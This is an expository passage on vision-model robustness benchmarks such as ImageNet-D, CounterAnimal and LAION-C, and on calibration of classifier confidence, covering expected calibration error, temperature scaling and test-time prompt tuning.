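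CLIP ViT-L/14 classified between 94% and 96% of the full pool correctly, so Zhang and colleagues made the test harder by keeping only the pictures that three CLIP models and an ordinary ResNet-50 all got wrong. Graduate students and then 679 crowd workers checked these pictures. The workers accepted a picture if they could recognise the object, or if the object could be used as the labelled one. The second condition admits some borderline cases, since many objects can be used as a bowl, for example.

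On the resulting test set, ResNet-101 scored 12.6% and CLIP ViT-B/16 scored 21.9%, compared with 67.7% and 68.0% on ImageNet. MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA-1.5 both scored 72.0%, but the chat models chose between only two answers, the correct one and the wrong one that CLIP ViT-L/14 rated most likely. Guessing would give 50%, so the original LLaVA, at 49.7%, did no better than chance. The chat models' scores can't be meaningfully compared with CLIP's.

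To test how much of the difficulty comes from the filter, Zhang and colleagues ran a control experiment in which they applied the same kind of filter to ordinary ImageNet photographs, keeping only those that all the chosen models got wrong.

| Model | ImageNet | Filtered ImageNet | ImageNet-D |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 68.0 | 11.1 | 21.9 |
| LLaVA (two answers) | 79.3 | 41.4 | 49.7 |
| MiniGPT-4 (two answers) | 88.8 | 65.2 | 72.0 |

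They conclude that synthetic pictures expose failures about as well as photographs do. But judging by the table, odd backgrounds and materials are not needed to get scores this low. Filtered ImageNet is even harder, perhaps partly because the filter selects mislabeled images. The checks on ImageNet-D should have reduced that problem there.

In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) reused the 3,764 pictures with unusual backgrounds. They used a segmentation model to separate the objects in each picture, then put each object on plain grey, enlarged it and passed it to the classifier. CLIP ViT-L/14 scored 17.6% on the whole pictures. It scored 60.4% when the researchers chose the object that a group of five CLIP models classified with the most confidence, and 68.0% when they used the true label to choose it.

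Backgrounds therefore cause many of CLIP's errors on these pictures, although some of the 43-point gain must again come from changing the input to a filter model. CLIP ViT-L/14 was one of the four filter models, so it should have scored zero instead of 17.6%. The entire 17.6% may come from using a different prompt or list of class names.

SigLIP, a later contrastive model not used in the filtering, scored 59.4% on the same pictures without masking. It scored 78.5% with masking, again using the true label to choose the object. The large difference between two web-trained models suggests that ImageNet-D mainly reflects weaknesses of OpenAI's CLIP rather than a general inability to handle odd scenes.

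### Animals on easy and hard backgrounds

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, looked for cases where CLIP relied on the background to recognise animals in real photographs. For each animal, they downloaded the latest 300 to 800 pictures from iNaturalist, removed any in which the animal was mislabelled, largely hidden or small, and sorted the rest by 14 types of background, such as snow, grass and sky. They then tested the CLIP ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-400M, with all 1,000 ImageNet classes as possible answers, and kept the animals on which its accuracy varied by more than five points between backgrounds. For each of these animals, they put photographs with the best-scoring background in an easy group and those with the worst in a hard group.

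The resulting test, CounterAnimal, covers 45 kinds of animals. The model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow but 70.9% of those on grass, and 87.8% of vultures in the sky but 41.8% of those in trees.

CLIP's accuracy determined the two groups, not a count of how often each background occurs. People still usually describe them as common and uncommon backgrounds, as *SwordBench* (2026) does, but a vulture in a tree is not unusual. It also has a different outline from a vulture in flight, so the two groups can differ in pose as well as background.

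| CLIP model | Training data | Easy | Hard | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | LAION-400M | 67.1 | 37.0 | 30.2 |
| ViT-B/32 | LAION-2B | 72.9 | 48.7 | 24.2 |
| ViT-B/32 | OpenAI | 69.1 | 45.6 | 23.5 |
| ViT-B/32 | DataComp | 76.0 | 53.7 | 22.2 |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-400M | 80.9 | 63.3 | 17.6 |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 82.2 | 66.3 | 16.0 |
| ViT-L/14 | OpenAI | 85.4 | 70.3 | 15.1 |
| ViT-L/14 | DataComp | 89.3 | 79.9 | 9.4 |

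The model used for the selection has the largest drop, six to eight points more than the same design trained on other data. The selection probably caused that extra drop. The other models were not used for the selection and still lose between 9 and 24 points, so the hard photographs are harder for CLIP models in general.

Wang and colleagues conclude that larger models and better-filtered training data reduce reliance on backgrounds, while more data alone does not. Such models do lose fewer percentage points of accuracy between the easy and hard groups, but they also make fewer errors on the easy group. The error rate of OpenAI's ViT-B/32 rises from 30.9% on the easy group to 54.4% on the hard group, or 1.8 times. The error rate of the DataComp ViT-L/14 rises from 10.7% to 20.1%, or 1.9 times, so by this measure the better model is no less sensitive to the change in background.

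### Whether CLIP relies on backgrounds more than ImageNet models do

The most disputed finding is that ImageNet classifiers lose less accuracy than CLIP models between the two groups. The project's web page, which uses the earlier title *Do CLIPs Always Generalize Better than ImageNet Models?*, states that models trained on ImageNet are more robust than CLIP. The later paper makes a narrower claim, that the shortcuts in CounterAnimal have limited influence on ImageNet models.

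The claim that CLIP relies on shortcuts is much easier to defend than the claim that it relies on them more than ImageNet classifiers do. Suppose CLIP and an ImageNet classifier rely on backgrounds equally, but on different ones. A test that keeps only the backgrounds on which CLIP does badly will make the ImageNet classifier look more robust, just as ImageNet-A makes a ResNet-50 look worse than it is. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they deliberately biased the set to reveal CLIP's shortcuts. To find out which kind of model is more prone to shortcuts, someone would need to sort the original photographs again by an ImageNet classifier's errors and compare the results.

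It is also unclear whether backgrounds cause most of the drop. Rubinstein and colleagues applied their masking method to CounterAnimal, reasoning that the gap should disappear if the background caused it. For CLIP ViT-L/14, the gap fell from 15.0 points to 8.5. They conclude that the background is only one factor and that the hard photographs may be harder for various other reasons.

The 8.5 points may overstate what those other reasons contribute, because an animal that blends into its surroundings is harder to cut out, so the masks could be worse for the hard group. They also tested AlphaCLIP, a version of CLIP that takes the mask as an extra input. Its gap fell only from 17.0 to 15.2 points, but this does not show that backgrounds hardly matter, because the model could still see them.

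Evidence is mixed from tests whose images were not chosen based on CLIP's errors. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) tested OpenAI's CLIP on Waterbirds, which places both water birds and land birds against water and land backgrounds. CLIP recognised 88.3% of water birds against water but 70.1% against land, and 99.1% of land birds against land but 90.5% against water. So CLIP does use backgrounds, and changing them lowers its accuracy by a similar amount to its drop on CounterAnimal.

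*From What to How* (2025), however, reports that CLIP resists spurious correlations better than linear classifiers do. The paper tested how well each model distinguishes images of a class from images that contain only something associated with that class. CLIP did worse when the class name had two meanings, as "crane" does, or when the image contained misleading text. Some of the spurious examples came from an earlier list of artefacts specific to one dataset, so this comparison may also be biased, possibly in CLIP's favour.

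These results support the view that CLIP has background shortcuts of its own. They don't show that it has more of them than an ImageNet classifier, and CounterAnimal's design can't settle that question. A later benchmark, *Concept Regions Matter* (2025), avoids part of this problem by generating the same set of backgrounds for 33 ImageNet classes. The classes include animals and objects such as dishwashers and submarines, and the backgrounds include water, snow, forest, desert and indoor scenes. Because every class appears on every background, a tester can compare backgrounds without using a model to decide which ones are hard.

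### Distortions that are rare on the web

ImageNet-C, a standard test since 2019, adds common faults such as blur and noise to ImageNet's photographs. Web images already contain plenty of blurred and noisy pictures, so it no longer tests web-trained models on anything new. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, designed six more artificial distortions, each at five strengths:

- Mosaic replaces each tile of the image with another picture of similar average colour.
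- Glitched shifts parts of the image sideways and misaligns its colours.
- Vertical lines redraws the image as short coloured strokes.
- Geometric shapes covers it with up to 1,000 squares, circles and stars.
- Stickers covers it with up to 1,200 small patches from other photographs.
- Luminance checkerboard makes alternate squares much lighter or darker.

They applied these distortions to 4,368 ImageNet validation photographs, grouped into 16 broad classes such as "dog" and "boat". They picked the distortions partly because models struggled with them in early trials, and set the highest strengths so that either people or a ViT-B did no better than chance.

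Li and colleagues offer three kinds of evidence that LAION-C's distortions are unfamiliar. They easily found LAION images that resemble ImageNet-C's corruptions. Models do worse on LAION-C than on a 16-class version of ImageNet-C. FID, which measures the distance between two collections of image vectors, was about 70 between LAION and LAION-C and about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C.

None of this measures how many mosaics or glitched pictures LAION contains. The difficulty argument is partly circular, since an image can be hard to recognize because little of the original picture is left. The FID result is better evidence, but it compares whole collections and can't rule out thousands of similar images in a corpus of billions. Glitch effects are already an artistic style, and the team based its version on a public program for making them. Such images are probably rare in LAION, but it would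 go too far to say that models trained on it have never seen any.

The human comparison used 19 students. Each saw an image for 2.5 seconds, then had 2 seconds to choose one of 16 icons. The warm-up used different distortions, so the students had no practice with those in the test.

| Observer | Luminance | Shapes | Stickers | Mosaic | Vertical lines | Glitched | All six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
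| EVA-G | 97.2 | 81.0 | 53.4 | 48.8 | 53.6 | 70.8 | 67.5 |
| EVA-02 | 93.6 | 76.4 | 40.6 | 53.6 | 58.2 | 78.2 | 66.8 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, fine-tuned | 98.6 | 55.4 | 22.4 | 52.6 | 49.8 | 68.2 | 57.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.4 | 21.2 | 7.0 | 28.0 | 18.8 | 20.8 | 19.9 |
| GPT-4o | 80.1 | 54.2 | 36.5 | 42.8 | 45.4 | 65.1 | 54.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.4 | 60.9 | 38.1 | 34.9 | 37.0 | 46.2 | 50.2 |
| Best human | 63.4 | 40.4 | 35.7 | 58.0 | 55.3 | 78.7 | 55.2 |
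| Average human | 53.1 | 34.3 | 29.1 | 50.8 | 43.6 | 71.0 | 47.0 |

Li and colleagues describe this as a change from people outperforming models to the best models matching or beating the best people. The models' lead comes almost entirely from luminance, shapes and stickers. The best human is still slightly ahead on mosaics and glitched images.

The human figures are also less exact than they look. The best human score, 55.2%, is the average of the top scores on each of the six distortions. Each student apparently saw only two distortions, so no single person achieved it. About six people attempted each distortion, on 300 images each, so each person's score has a margin of error of five or six points. These uncertainties are too small to overturn the models' lead on shapes and luminance, but they could easily change the ranking on vertical lines.

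A higher score does not necessarily mean that a model is better at recognizing the object itself. At full strength, stickers cover 92% of the object, and Li and colleagues suggest that models may infer the answer from the visible background. The models' mistakes also overlap only modestly with people's, no more than in older studies. People also had a time limit, and might make out more of a covered object if they could study it for longer.

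Unlike the other three tests, LAION-C has a direct check on whether its distorted images still contain enough information to be classified correctly. For this check, Li and colleagues fine-tuned a large CLIP-based model on about 336,000 ImageNet training photographs with the same distortions.

| | Mosaic | Vertical lines | Glitched | Luminance | Shapes | Stickers | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
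| Before | 45.2 | 51.2 | 69.8 | 88.2 | 64.4 | 24.6 | 57.2 |
| After | 80.6 | 93.6 | 96.8 | 97.8 | 89.8 | 67.4 | 87.7 |

Most of the images are therefore classifiable, and a score of 57% mainly reflects a lack of experience with the distortions. Fine-tuning raises accuracy on vertical lines to 93.6%, so those images still contain nearly all the information needed to classify them. The strongest mosaics may preserve less, because even the fine-tuned model got only 47.7% right.

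### Selecting, generating and distorting

Of the three strategies, selection by failure is the least informative about why models fail. It collects whatever the filter model gets wrong, so ImageNet-Hard contains unfamiliar objects, pictures with several objects, unreadable sketches and bad labels. ImageNet-Hard's advantage is that most of its images are real ones that a user might submit. Sorting photographs by background, as CounterAnimal does, narrows the possible causes, but the two groups still differ in other ways. CounterAnimal also takes its class names from ImageNet, and Volkov and colleagues count it among the sets that inherit ImageNet's labelling problems.

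Generating images lets researchers control what appears in them, but ImageNet-D largely gave up that advantage by filtering the results. The unfiltered pool would have been a cleaner test of unusual combinations, and CLIP reached about 95% accuracy on it. That result deserves more attention than the low scores on the final set, although a generator may draw objects in an especially typical way.

Distorting photographs comes closest to testing unfamiliar input, because the same photograph is available with and without the change. The fine-tuned model in LAION-C scored 99.8% on the undistorted photographs before it saw any distortions, so nearly all its errors on the distorted versions come from the distortion. But the test is less realistic, since few users will ever need to classify a photograph hidden behind 1,000 stars and circles. Li and colleagues' results also suggest that doing well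 on one kind of distortion doesn't guarantee doing well on another. BEiT-v2, a vision transformer that learned by predicting hidden patches, gets 43.8% on stickers but only 11.8% on shapes, although both cover the object.

All four tests are public, so developers can train later models on them. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) trains classifiers on CounterAnimal photographs in which each species appears against only one background, then tests them mostly on the reverse pairing. This is a reasonable experiment, but CounterAnimal is no longer an unseen test for those models. Most of ImageNet-Hard's images came from test sets that were already public, so models could have been trained on them even before ImageNet-Hard was released.

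Removing copies of the test images from a training corpus would not be enough to protect ImageNet-D and LAION-C, because anyone can produce more images of the same kind. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a small ResNet-18 on generated pictures that the filter models had classified correctly. Its accuracy rose from 8.6% to 27.9% on ImageNet-D and from 21.5% to 26.1% on ObjectNet, so some of what it learned carried over to real photographs. Fine-tuning on LAION-C's distortions raised accuracy by 30 points, so Li and colleagues ask developers not to train on them except for analysis.

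Experience with ImageNet-C suggests that such requests may not be enough. Li and colleagues recall that some training techniques that seemed to improve robustness on ImageNet-C worked only because they altered training images in ways that resembled the test's distortions. Synthetic tests are at least quick to replace. A researcher can invent a seventh distortion and apply it to the same photographs in an afternoon, while a new version of ImageNet-Hard would need a new filter model and another round of label checking.

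## Whether the models' confidence matches their accuracy

A classifier gives a probability with each answer, and people can use it to decide which answers to check. For example, an archive might label 1,000 sketches by computer, accept every answer with at least 95% confidence and send the rest to a person (all figures here are invented). Its old model gets 50% of the sketches right. It reaches 95% confidence on 100 of them and is wrong on three, so three mistakes go unnoticed. A new model gets 80% right. It reaches 95% confidence on 700 sketches and is wrong on 70 of them, so about 23 times as many mistakes go unnoticed even though the model is more accurate overall.

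The archive's rule would be safe if the model were well calibrated, meaning that answers given with 95% confidence were right 95% of the time. Top-1 accuracy does not measure calibration, because it counts every mistake the same regardless of the model's confidence.

### Expected calibration error

A model's confidence in an answer is the probability it gives to the class it chose. The usual measure of calibration, expected calibration error (ECE), sorts a model's answers into $m$ bins by confidence and compares average confidence with accuracy in each bin. If bin $B_i$ holds $|B_i|$ of the $n$ answers, then

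$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{|B_i|}{n}\,\big|\text{accuracy}(B_i)-\text{confidence}(B_i)\big|$$

Here is an invented example with 1,000 answers in three bins.

| Answers in the bin | Average confidence | Accuracy | Difference | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 95% | 88% | 7 points | 3.5 |
| 300 | 70% | 60% | 10 points | 3.0 |
| 200 | 40% | 45% | 5 points | 1.0 |

The ECE is 7.5 points. Over all 1,000 answers, average confidence is 76.5% and accuracy is 71%. This 5.5-point difference is smaller than the ECE because the model's underconfidence in the last bin partly cancels its overconfidence in the other two.

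Higher accuracy limits how overconfident a model can be on average. Confidence can't exceed 100%, so average overconfidence can't exceed the error rate. ResNet-101 is less than 5% accurate on ImageNet-A, so its limit there is just over 95 points. For PE-Core, the limit is 7.4 points on ImageNet-A, 3.5 on ImageNet-R, 11.8 on ObjectNet and 23.5 on ImageNet-Sketch. But these are averages over whole test sets, and a model could be much more overconfident on one kind of picture. Higher accuracy also doesn't limit underconfidence in this way.

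Wrong labels also distort the measurement, because a confident right answer then counts as an error. If 5.8% of ImageNet-A's labels are wrong, as the audit by Volkov and colleagues suggests, a model that recognised every object with full confidence would seem overconfident by up to 5.8 points. That is most of the 7.4 points of overconfidence possible for PE-Core.

### How binning changes the measurement

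With few bins, opposite errors can cancel inside a bin. Suppose half of a bin's answers have 60% confidence, the other half have 80%, and both halves are right 70% of the time. The bin's average confidence equals its accuracy, so the bin adds nothing to the ECE, even though confidence is 10 points too low for the first half and 10 points too high for the second.

With many bins, each one holds few answers, so its measured accuracy varies by chance. Because the formula takes absolute differences, this variation adds to the ECE even when the model is perfectly calibrated. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) used 100 bins with equal numbers of images, which puts 75 ImageNet-A photographs in each. If a perfectly calibrated model had about 70% confidence in every bin, chance alone would give it an ECE of about 4.2 points on ImageNet-A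 and about 2.1 on ImageNet-R, which has 300 images per bin. With 15 bins, its ECE on ImageNet-A would be about 1.6.

This bias also depends on accuracy. Let $A$ be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let $C$ be the confidence. For a version of the measure that squares the differences, Minderer and colleagues show that chance adds, in a bin of $n_i$ answers,

$$\frac{1}{n_i}\big(\text{Var}(A)+\text{Var}(C)-2\,\text{Cov}(A,C)\big)$$

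$\text{Var}(A)$ is largest when half the answers are right and shrinks as accuracy approaches 100%. The last term lowers the bias for models that are more confident when they are right. A more accurate model can therefore have a lower measured calibration error without being better calibrated. When Minderer and colleagues compared ResNets, they found that calibration seemed to improve with accuracy under one choice of bin count and to worsen under another.

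An expected calibration error (ECE) is hard to interpret without knowing the number of bins and the size of the test set, and a difference of a point or two between papers may not reflect a real difference in calibration.

### Temperature scaling

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) increased concern about overconfidence by comparing older and newer networks. On CIFAR-100, a set of tiny images in 100 classes, a small five-layer network had an average confidence close to its accuracy, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 4.9 points. A 110-layer ResNet was more accurate but much too confident, with an ECE of 16.5 points.

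The training loss may explain why networks are overconfident. The loss is higher when a network gives the correct label a lower probability. Once a large network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can lower the loss further only by becoming more confident. That confidence carries over to new images, where the network makes more mistakes.

Temperature scaling is a simple correction. It divides all of a network's class scores $z_k$ by one number $T$ before converting them into probabilities:

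$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature $T$ above 1 makes the probabilities more equal, and one below 1 makes them more extreme. The order of the classes stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change. Developers choose the $T$ that gives the highest probability to the correct labels on images kept out of training.

CLIP already divides its cosine similarities by a temperature it learned in training, so temperature scaling just replaces that number. In the earlier example of the cartoon lighthouse, a temperature of 0.01 gave "lighthouse" a probability of 87.6%. Setting $T=2$ raises the temperature to 0.02, which lowers "lighthouse" to 69%, still ahead of "candle" at 25% and "church" at 6%.

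In this way, Guo and colleagues cut ECE on ImageNet from 5.5 points to 1.9 for a ResNet-152 and from 6.3 to 2.0 for a DenseNet-161. More flexible corrections, with a separate number for each class or a separate adjustment for each bin, did no better there. But Guo and colleagues assumed that the images used to choose $T$ come from the same distribution as the test images, and ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R, ObjectNet and ImageNet-Sketch are designed to violate that assumption.

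For example, a two-class classifier might have 90% confidence on every photograph but only 85% accuracy. A temperature of about 1.27 would lower its confidence to match. If the same classifier has 80% confidence and 55% accuracy on sketches, that temperature lowers its confidence on them to 75%, which removes only 5 of the 25 points of overconfidence.

Minderer and colleagues found that most of their models were slightly overconfident on ImageNet and became more so as ImageNet-C's artificial distortions grew stronger. A single temperature fitted on ImageNet can't remove overconfidence that varies with the strength of the shift.

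### Overconfidence on photographs chosen for being misclassified

Hendrycks and colleagues measured both accuracy and calibration on ImageNet-A, using a version of calibration error that squares the differences between confidence and accuracy. A newly trained ResNet-50 classifies only about 2% of the photographs correctly, so its average confidence would have to be about 2% for it to be well calibrated. Some mistakes are plainly overconfident. For example, one network wrongly labelled a picture "banana" with high confidence, but classified it correctly after the researchers altered the colours.

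However, ImageNet-A exaggerates this overconfidence because it was built from photographs that a network had misclassified. A perfectly calibrated network that is 60% confident on each of 100 photographs gets 60 right and 40 wrong. On a test set of only those 40 mistakes, it would show 60% confidence and 0% accuracy, although its confidence was exactly right for the original 100. Any network would look overconfident on a set made only of its own mistakes, unless its confidence were close to zero.

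Other ResNets have the same disadvantage to a lesser degree, so the filter may explain part of any calibration advantage CLIP has over them on ImageNet-A. ImageNet-R and ObjectNet had no such filter, so they allow a fairer comparison between CLIP and these ResNets.

### Calibration across model families

Minderer and colleagues tested whether the overconfidence that Guo and colleagues had found was still a general problem in 2021. They evaluated 180 models on ImageNet, ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A and 75 versions of ImageNet-C, but not on ObjectNet or ImageNet-Sketch. The main comparison included ResNets with different kinds of pretraining, vision transformers, MLP-Mixer (a network with neither convolutions nor attention layers) and two CLIP models. All except the CLIP models, which classified images zero-shot, had been trained on ImageNet.

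They held back a fifth of ImageNet's validation images to fit a temperature for each model, then measured its ECE with and without that temperature. For ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R, they kept only the scores for the 200 possible classes. Removing the other 800 classes usually raises both confidence and accuracy, but not necessarily by the same amount, so an ECE for 200 classes isn't directly comparable with one for 1,000.

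On ImageNet, ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, no other model was both more accurate and better calibrated than the best vision transformers and MLP-Mixer models. Minderer and colleagues call CLIP "well-calibrated given its accuracy" on ImageNet, which is a weaker claim than saying it was among the best calibrated of all. The study included only two CLIP models, both from one developer, so it can't show how CLIP's calibration depends on its training data.

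In most model families, larger models were slightly worse calibrated on ImageNet but better calibrated under strong distortions. Across the shifted sets, calibration error and classification error tended to rise and fall together. Some of that link is expected, because an accurate model has less room to be overconfident.

The amount of pretraining data made little difference to calibration. Minderer and colleagues compared versions of BiT, a family of ResNets, pretrained on three datasets and then fine-tuned on ImageNet. These are their ECEs on ImageNet after temperature scaling, in points.

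| Pretraining data | Smaller BiT (R50x1) | Larger BiT (R101x3) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 1.3 million images | 1.85 | 2.72 |
| ImageNet-21k, 12.8 million images | 1.82 | 3.11 |
| JFT-300, 300 million images | 1.85 | 2.36 |

More data raised accuracy, especially for the larger model, but the smaller model's expected calibration error (ECE) barely changed. Minderer and colleagues suspect that network design matters more than the amount of data, since the two best-calibrated families don't use convolutions. They did not isolate the cause, and the table covers only ImageNet's own photographs, so web images might still improve calibration on drawings.

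### Models that are not confident enough

One family in the study, EfficientNet-NoisyStudent, had the opposite problem. It was underconfident on ImageNet and seemed to become better calibrated on distorted images.

Underconfidence can produce this result by coincidence. In the two-class example, a model could have 70% confidence and 85% accuracy on photographs, but 60% for both on sketches. Its ECE would fall from 15 points to zero under the shift, but only because its accuracy fell further than its confidence, which had been too low on photographs. Correcting the model with a temperature fitted on photographs would raise its confidence on sketches to about 70%, making it 10 points overconfident there. After Minderer and colleagues applied a temperature fitted on ImageNet to the real model family, its calibration also got worse as distortion increased.

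They trace the underconfidence to label smoothing, which only this family used in training. Label smoothing trains the network to give the correct class slightly less than 100% probability and spreads the remainder over the other classes. To test the explanation, they trained EfficientNets with different amounts of smoothing. Without temperature scaling, some smoothing always gave the lowest ECE on ImageNet-C, and the best amount depended on how strong the distortion was. After temperature scaling, the network trained without smoothing had the lowest ECE at every strength.

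A low ECE on a shifted set is therefore weak evidence that a model adjusts its confidence to harder images. A low ECE on both ImageNet and the shifted set, with the same temperature for both, would be better evidence.

### ViT-22B

Djolonga and colleagues extended the Minderer team's comparison to ViT-22B, a 22-billion-parameter vision transformer fine-tuned on ImageNet. The model improved on the best earlier combinations of accuracy and calibration on ImageNet, both with and without temperature scaling.

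They also tested it on ImageNet-C, alongside a vision transformer of about 300 million parameters (ViT-L) and Plex-L, a version of ViT-L with two additions meant to improve its estimates of uncertainty. One efficiently combines the predictions of several variants of the network, and the other accounts for some images having less reliable labels. The last column of the table shows scores for selective prediction, in which a model may decline to classify the images it is least sure about.

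| Model | Accuracy | ECE, in points | Selective prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L | 70.1 | 5 | 0.91 |
| Plex-L | 71.3 | 2 | 0.91 |
| ViT-22B | 83.7 | 1 | 0.97 |

ViT-22B's confidence differs from its accuracy by about one percentage point on average, even though it gets one distorted image in six wrong. For Plex-L, a network about 70 times smaller, the gap is two points, so good calibration doesn't require a very large model.

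The ImageNet-C result makes it less likely that ViT-22B is calibrated only on clean photographs. It may not extend to drawings or unusual viewpoints, because ImageNet-C's faults, such as blur and noise, are common in web images, and fine-tuning on ImageNet lowers effective robustness on natural shifts.

### Adaptation can raise accuracy and confidence at different rates

Adjusting a model to new images can damage its calibration, because some methods reward confidence directly. Test-time prompt tuning (TPT) is a good example. For each test image it makes several altered views, such as random crops, and keeps the ones on which CLIP is most confident. It then adjusts the wording vectors in the class-name prompts to lower the entropy of the average prediction,

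$$H=-\sum_{k} \bar p_k\log \bar p_k$$

where $\bar p_k$ is the average probability of class $k$ over those views. Entropy is lowest when one class has all the probability, and it makes no difference whether that class is the right one. TPT has no labels to tell it, so it pushes the model towards greater confidence in right and wrong answers alike.

Discarding uncertain views can improve accuracy. In Huang and colleagues' comparison of adaptation methods, TPT raised CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet-A from 47.9% to 52.1%. If average confidence rose from 50% to 65% at the same time (hypothetical figures), overconfidence would grow from about 2 percentage points to 13.

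C-TPT and A-TPT are versions of TPT designed to limit this damage to calibration by constraining how the class-name vectors are arranged. Huang and colleagues report how these constraints affect accuracy.

| Method | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 66.7 | 47.9 | 74.0 | 46.1 |
| TPT | 68.9 | 52.1 | 76.5 | 47.9 |
| C-TPT | 65.9 | 46.8 | 71.7 | 44.0 |
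| A-TPT | 68.5 | 51.7 | 77.0 | 47.5 |

C-TPT loses all of TPT's accuracy gain and scores below the unadapted model on every set, while A-TPT keeps nearly all of the gain. Better calibration therefore need not lower accuracy much, but a user who chose C-TPT for its confidence estimates would get more wrong predictions.

TPT normally restores the original prompt after each image. When Huang and colleagues let changes to the prompt accumulate, accuracy fell below 10% within the first 2,000 images and ended near 3%. They attribute the collapse to early errors that later updates reinforced. The objective still rewards confident predictions during such a collapse, so rising confidence would be poor evidence that adaptation was working.

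Ordinary training with labels can create the same conflict. Minderer and colleagues pretrained a large BiT network for different lengths of time before fine-tuning it on ImageNet. Longer pretraining raised its accuracy from 76.8% to 82.4% but also raised its ECE from 1.9 points to 2.8. Guo and colleagues saw a similar effect late in training on CIFAR-100, where the error rate fell from 29% to 27% while the predicted probabilities got worse.

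Fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet could also make it more overconfident on renditions. The loss rewards confidence on ordinary photographs, while accuracy on renditions falls. This will happen unless confidence on renditions falls as far as accuracy does. A temperature fitted on ImageNet would not reveal the problem, because the problem does not affect the images used to fit it.

### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

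A model can be perfectly calibrated and still give no help in finding its mistakes. If it has 80% confidence on every image and gets 80% right, its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero, but its confidence doesn't indicate which answers to check. Another model might have 60% confidence on 800 images that it gets right and 50% on 200 that it gets wrong. Its ECE is 42 points, yet a person who reviewed the 200 least confident answers would catch every mistake.

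Plex-L is a milder real case. Its ECE on ImageNet-C is less than half of ViT-L's, but its selective prediction score is the same. Plex-L's additions brought its confidence closer to its accuracy without making it noticeably better at identifying the images it gets wrong.

To measure ranking on ImageNet-A, Hendrycks and colleagues sorted each model's answers from most to least confident. They computed accuracy on the most confident 10%, 20% and so on, and took the area under the resulting curve. This area depends heavily on accuracy, though. For a model with accuracy $a$, a random order gives an area of about $a$, and a perfect order gives

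$$a-a\ln a$$

A ResNet-50 with 2.2% accuracy can't score above about 10%, however well it ranks its answers. PE-Core, with 92.6% accuracy, would score about 93% with a random order and 99.7% with a perfect one. Comparing the raw scores would mostly show that PE-Core is more accurate. A fairer comparison would measure how far each model's score rises from its random-order score towards its perfect-order score.

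The difference between ranking and calibration also affects which model Minderer and colleagues recommend. They compared pairs of models on a task where a model may decline to answer for a fixed penalty. In one pair, the larger BiT model was eight points more accurate, but its ECE was 0.9 points worse. The larger model had a lower overall penalty unless it declined more than 70% of the images, and most other pairs gave similar results, including on ImageNet-R. Minderer and colleagues therefore recommend the most accurate model for this kind of task.

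But they fixed the share of images that each model declined, so the cost depends only on accuracy and on how each model ranks its answers by confidence. Inflating every confidence without changing that order would leave the cost the same, but it would change how many answers the archive accepts with its 95% threshold. The recommendation therefore holds for someone who can check a fixed share of the images, say 20%, and is less safe for someone who relies on a fixed threshold.

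Even uncalibrated confidence can also be useful for comparing groups of images. Huang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.92 between CLIP's average confidence on a batch of images and its accuracy on that batch. The correlation could be that high even if CLIP were 20 points too confident on every batch. A developer could use average confidence to notice that a new batch is harder than usual, but would need some labelled images to know how many answers are wrong.

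Images of objects outside the list of classes are a harder test of ranking by confidence, because every possible answer is wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues built ImageNet-O from 2,000 pictures of such objects that a ResNet-50 had labelled with high confidence. They mixed these with ordinary ImageNet photographs and scored how well low confidence identified the unknown objects. Chance on this measure is 16.7% and a perfect score is 100%. A ResNet-50 scored 16.2%, partly because the pictures were chosen using a ResNet-50's confident errors. DeiT-base, a vision transformer, scored 24.8%.

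Djolonga and colleagues tested ViT-22B on an easier version of the task, separating ImageNet's photographs from scenes in Places365. It was easier because nobody had selected the scenes to fool a model. Given one picture of each kind, the model would rank them correctly about 88% of the time, compared with 83% for ViT-L and 50% for guessing.
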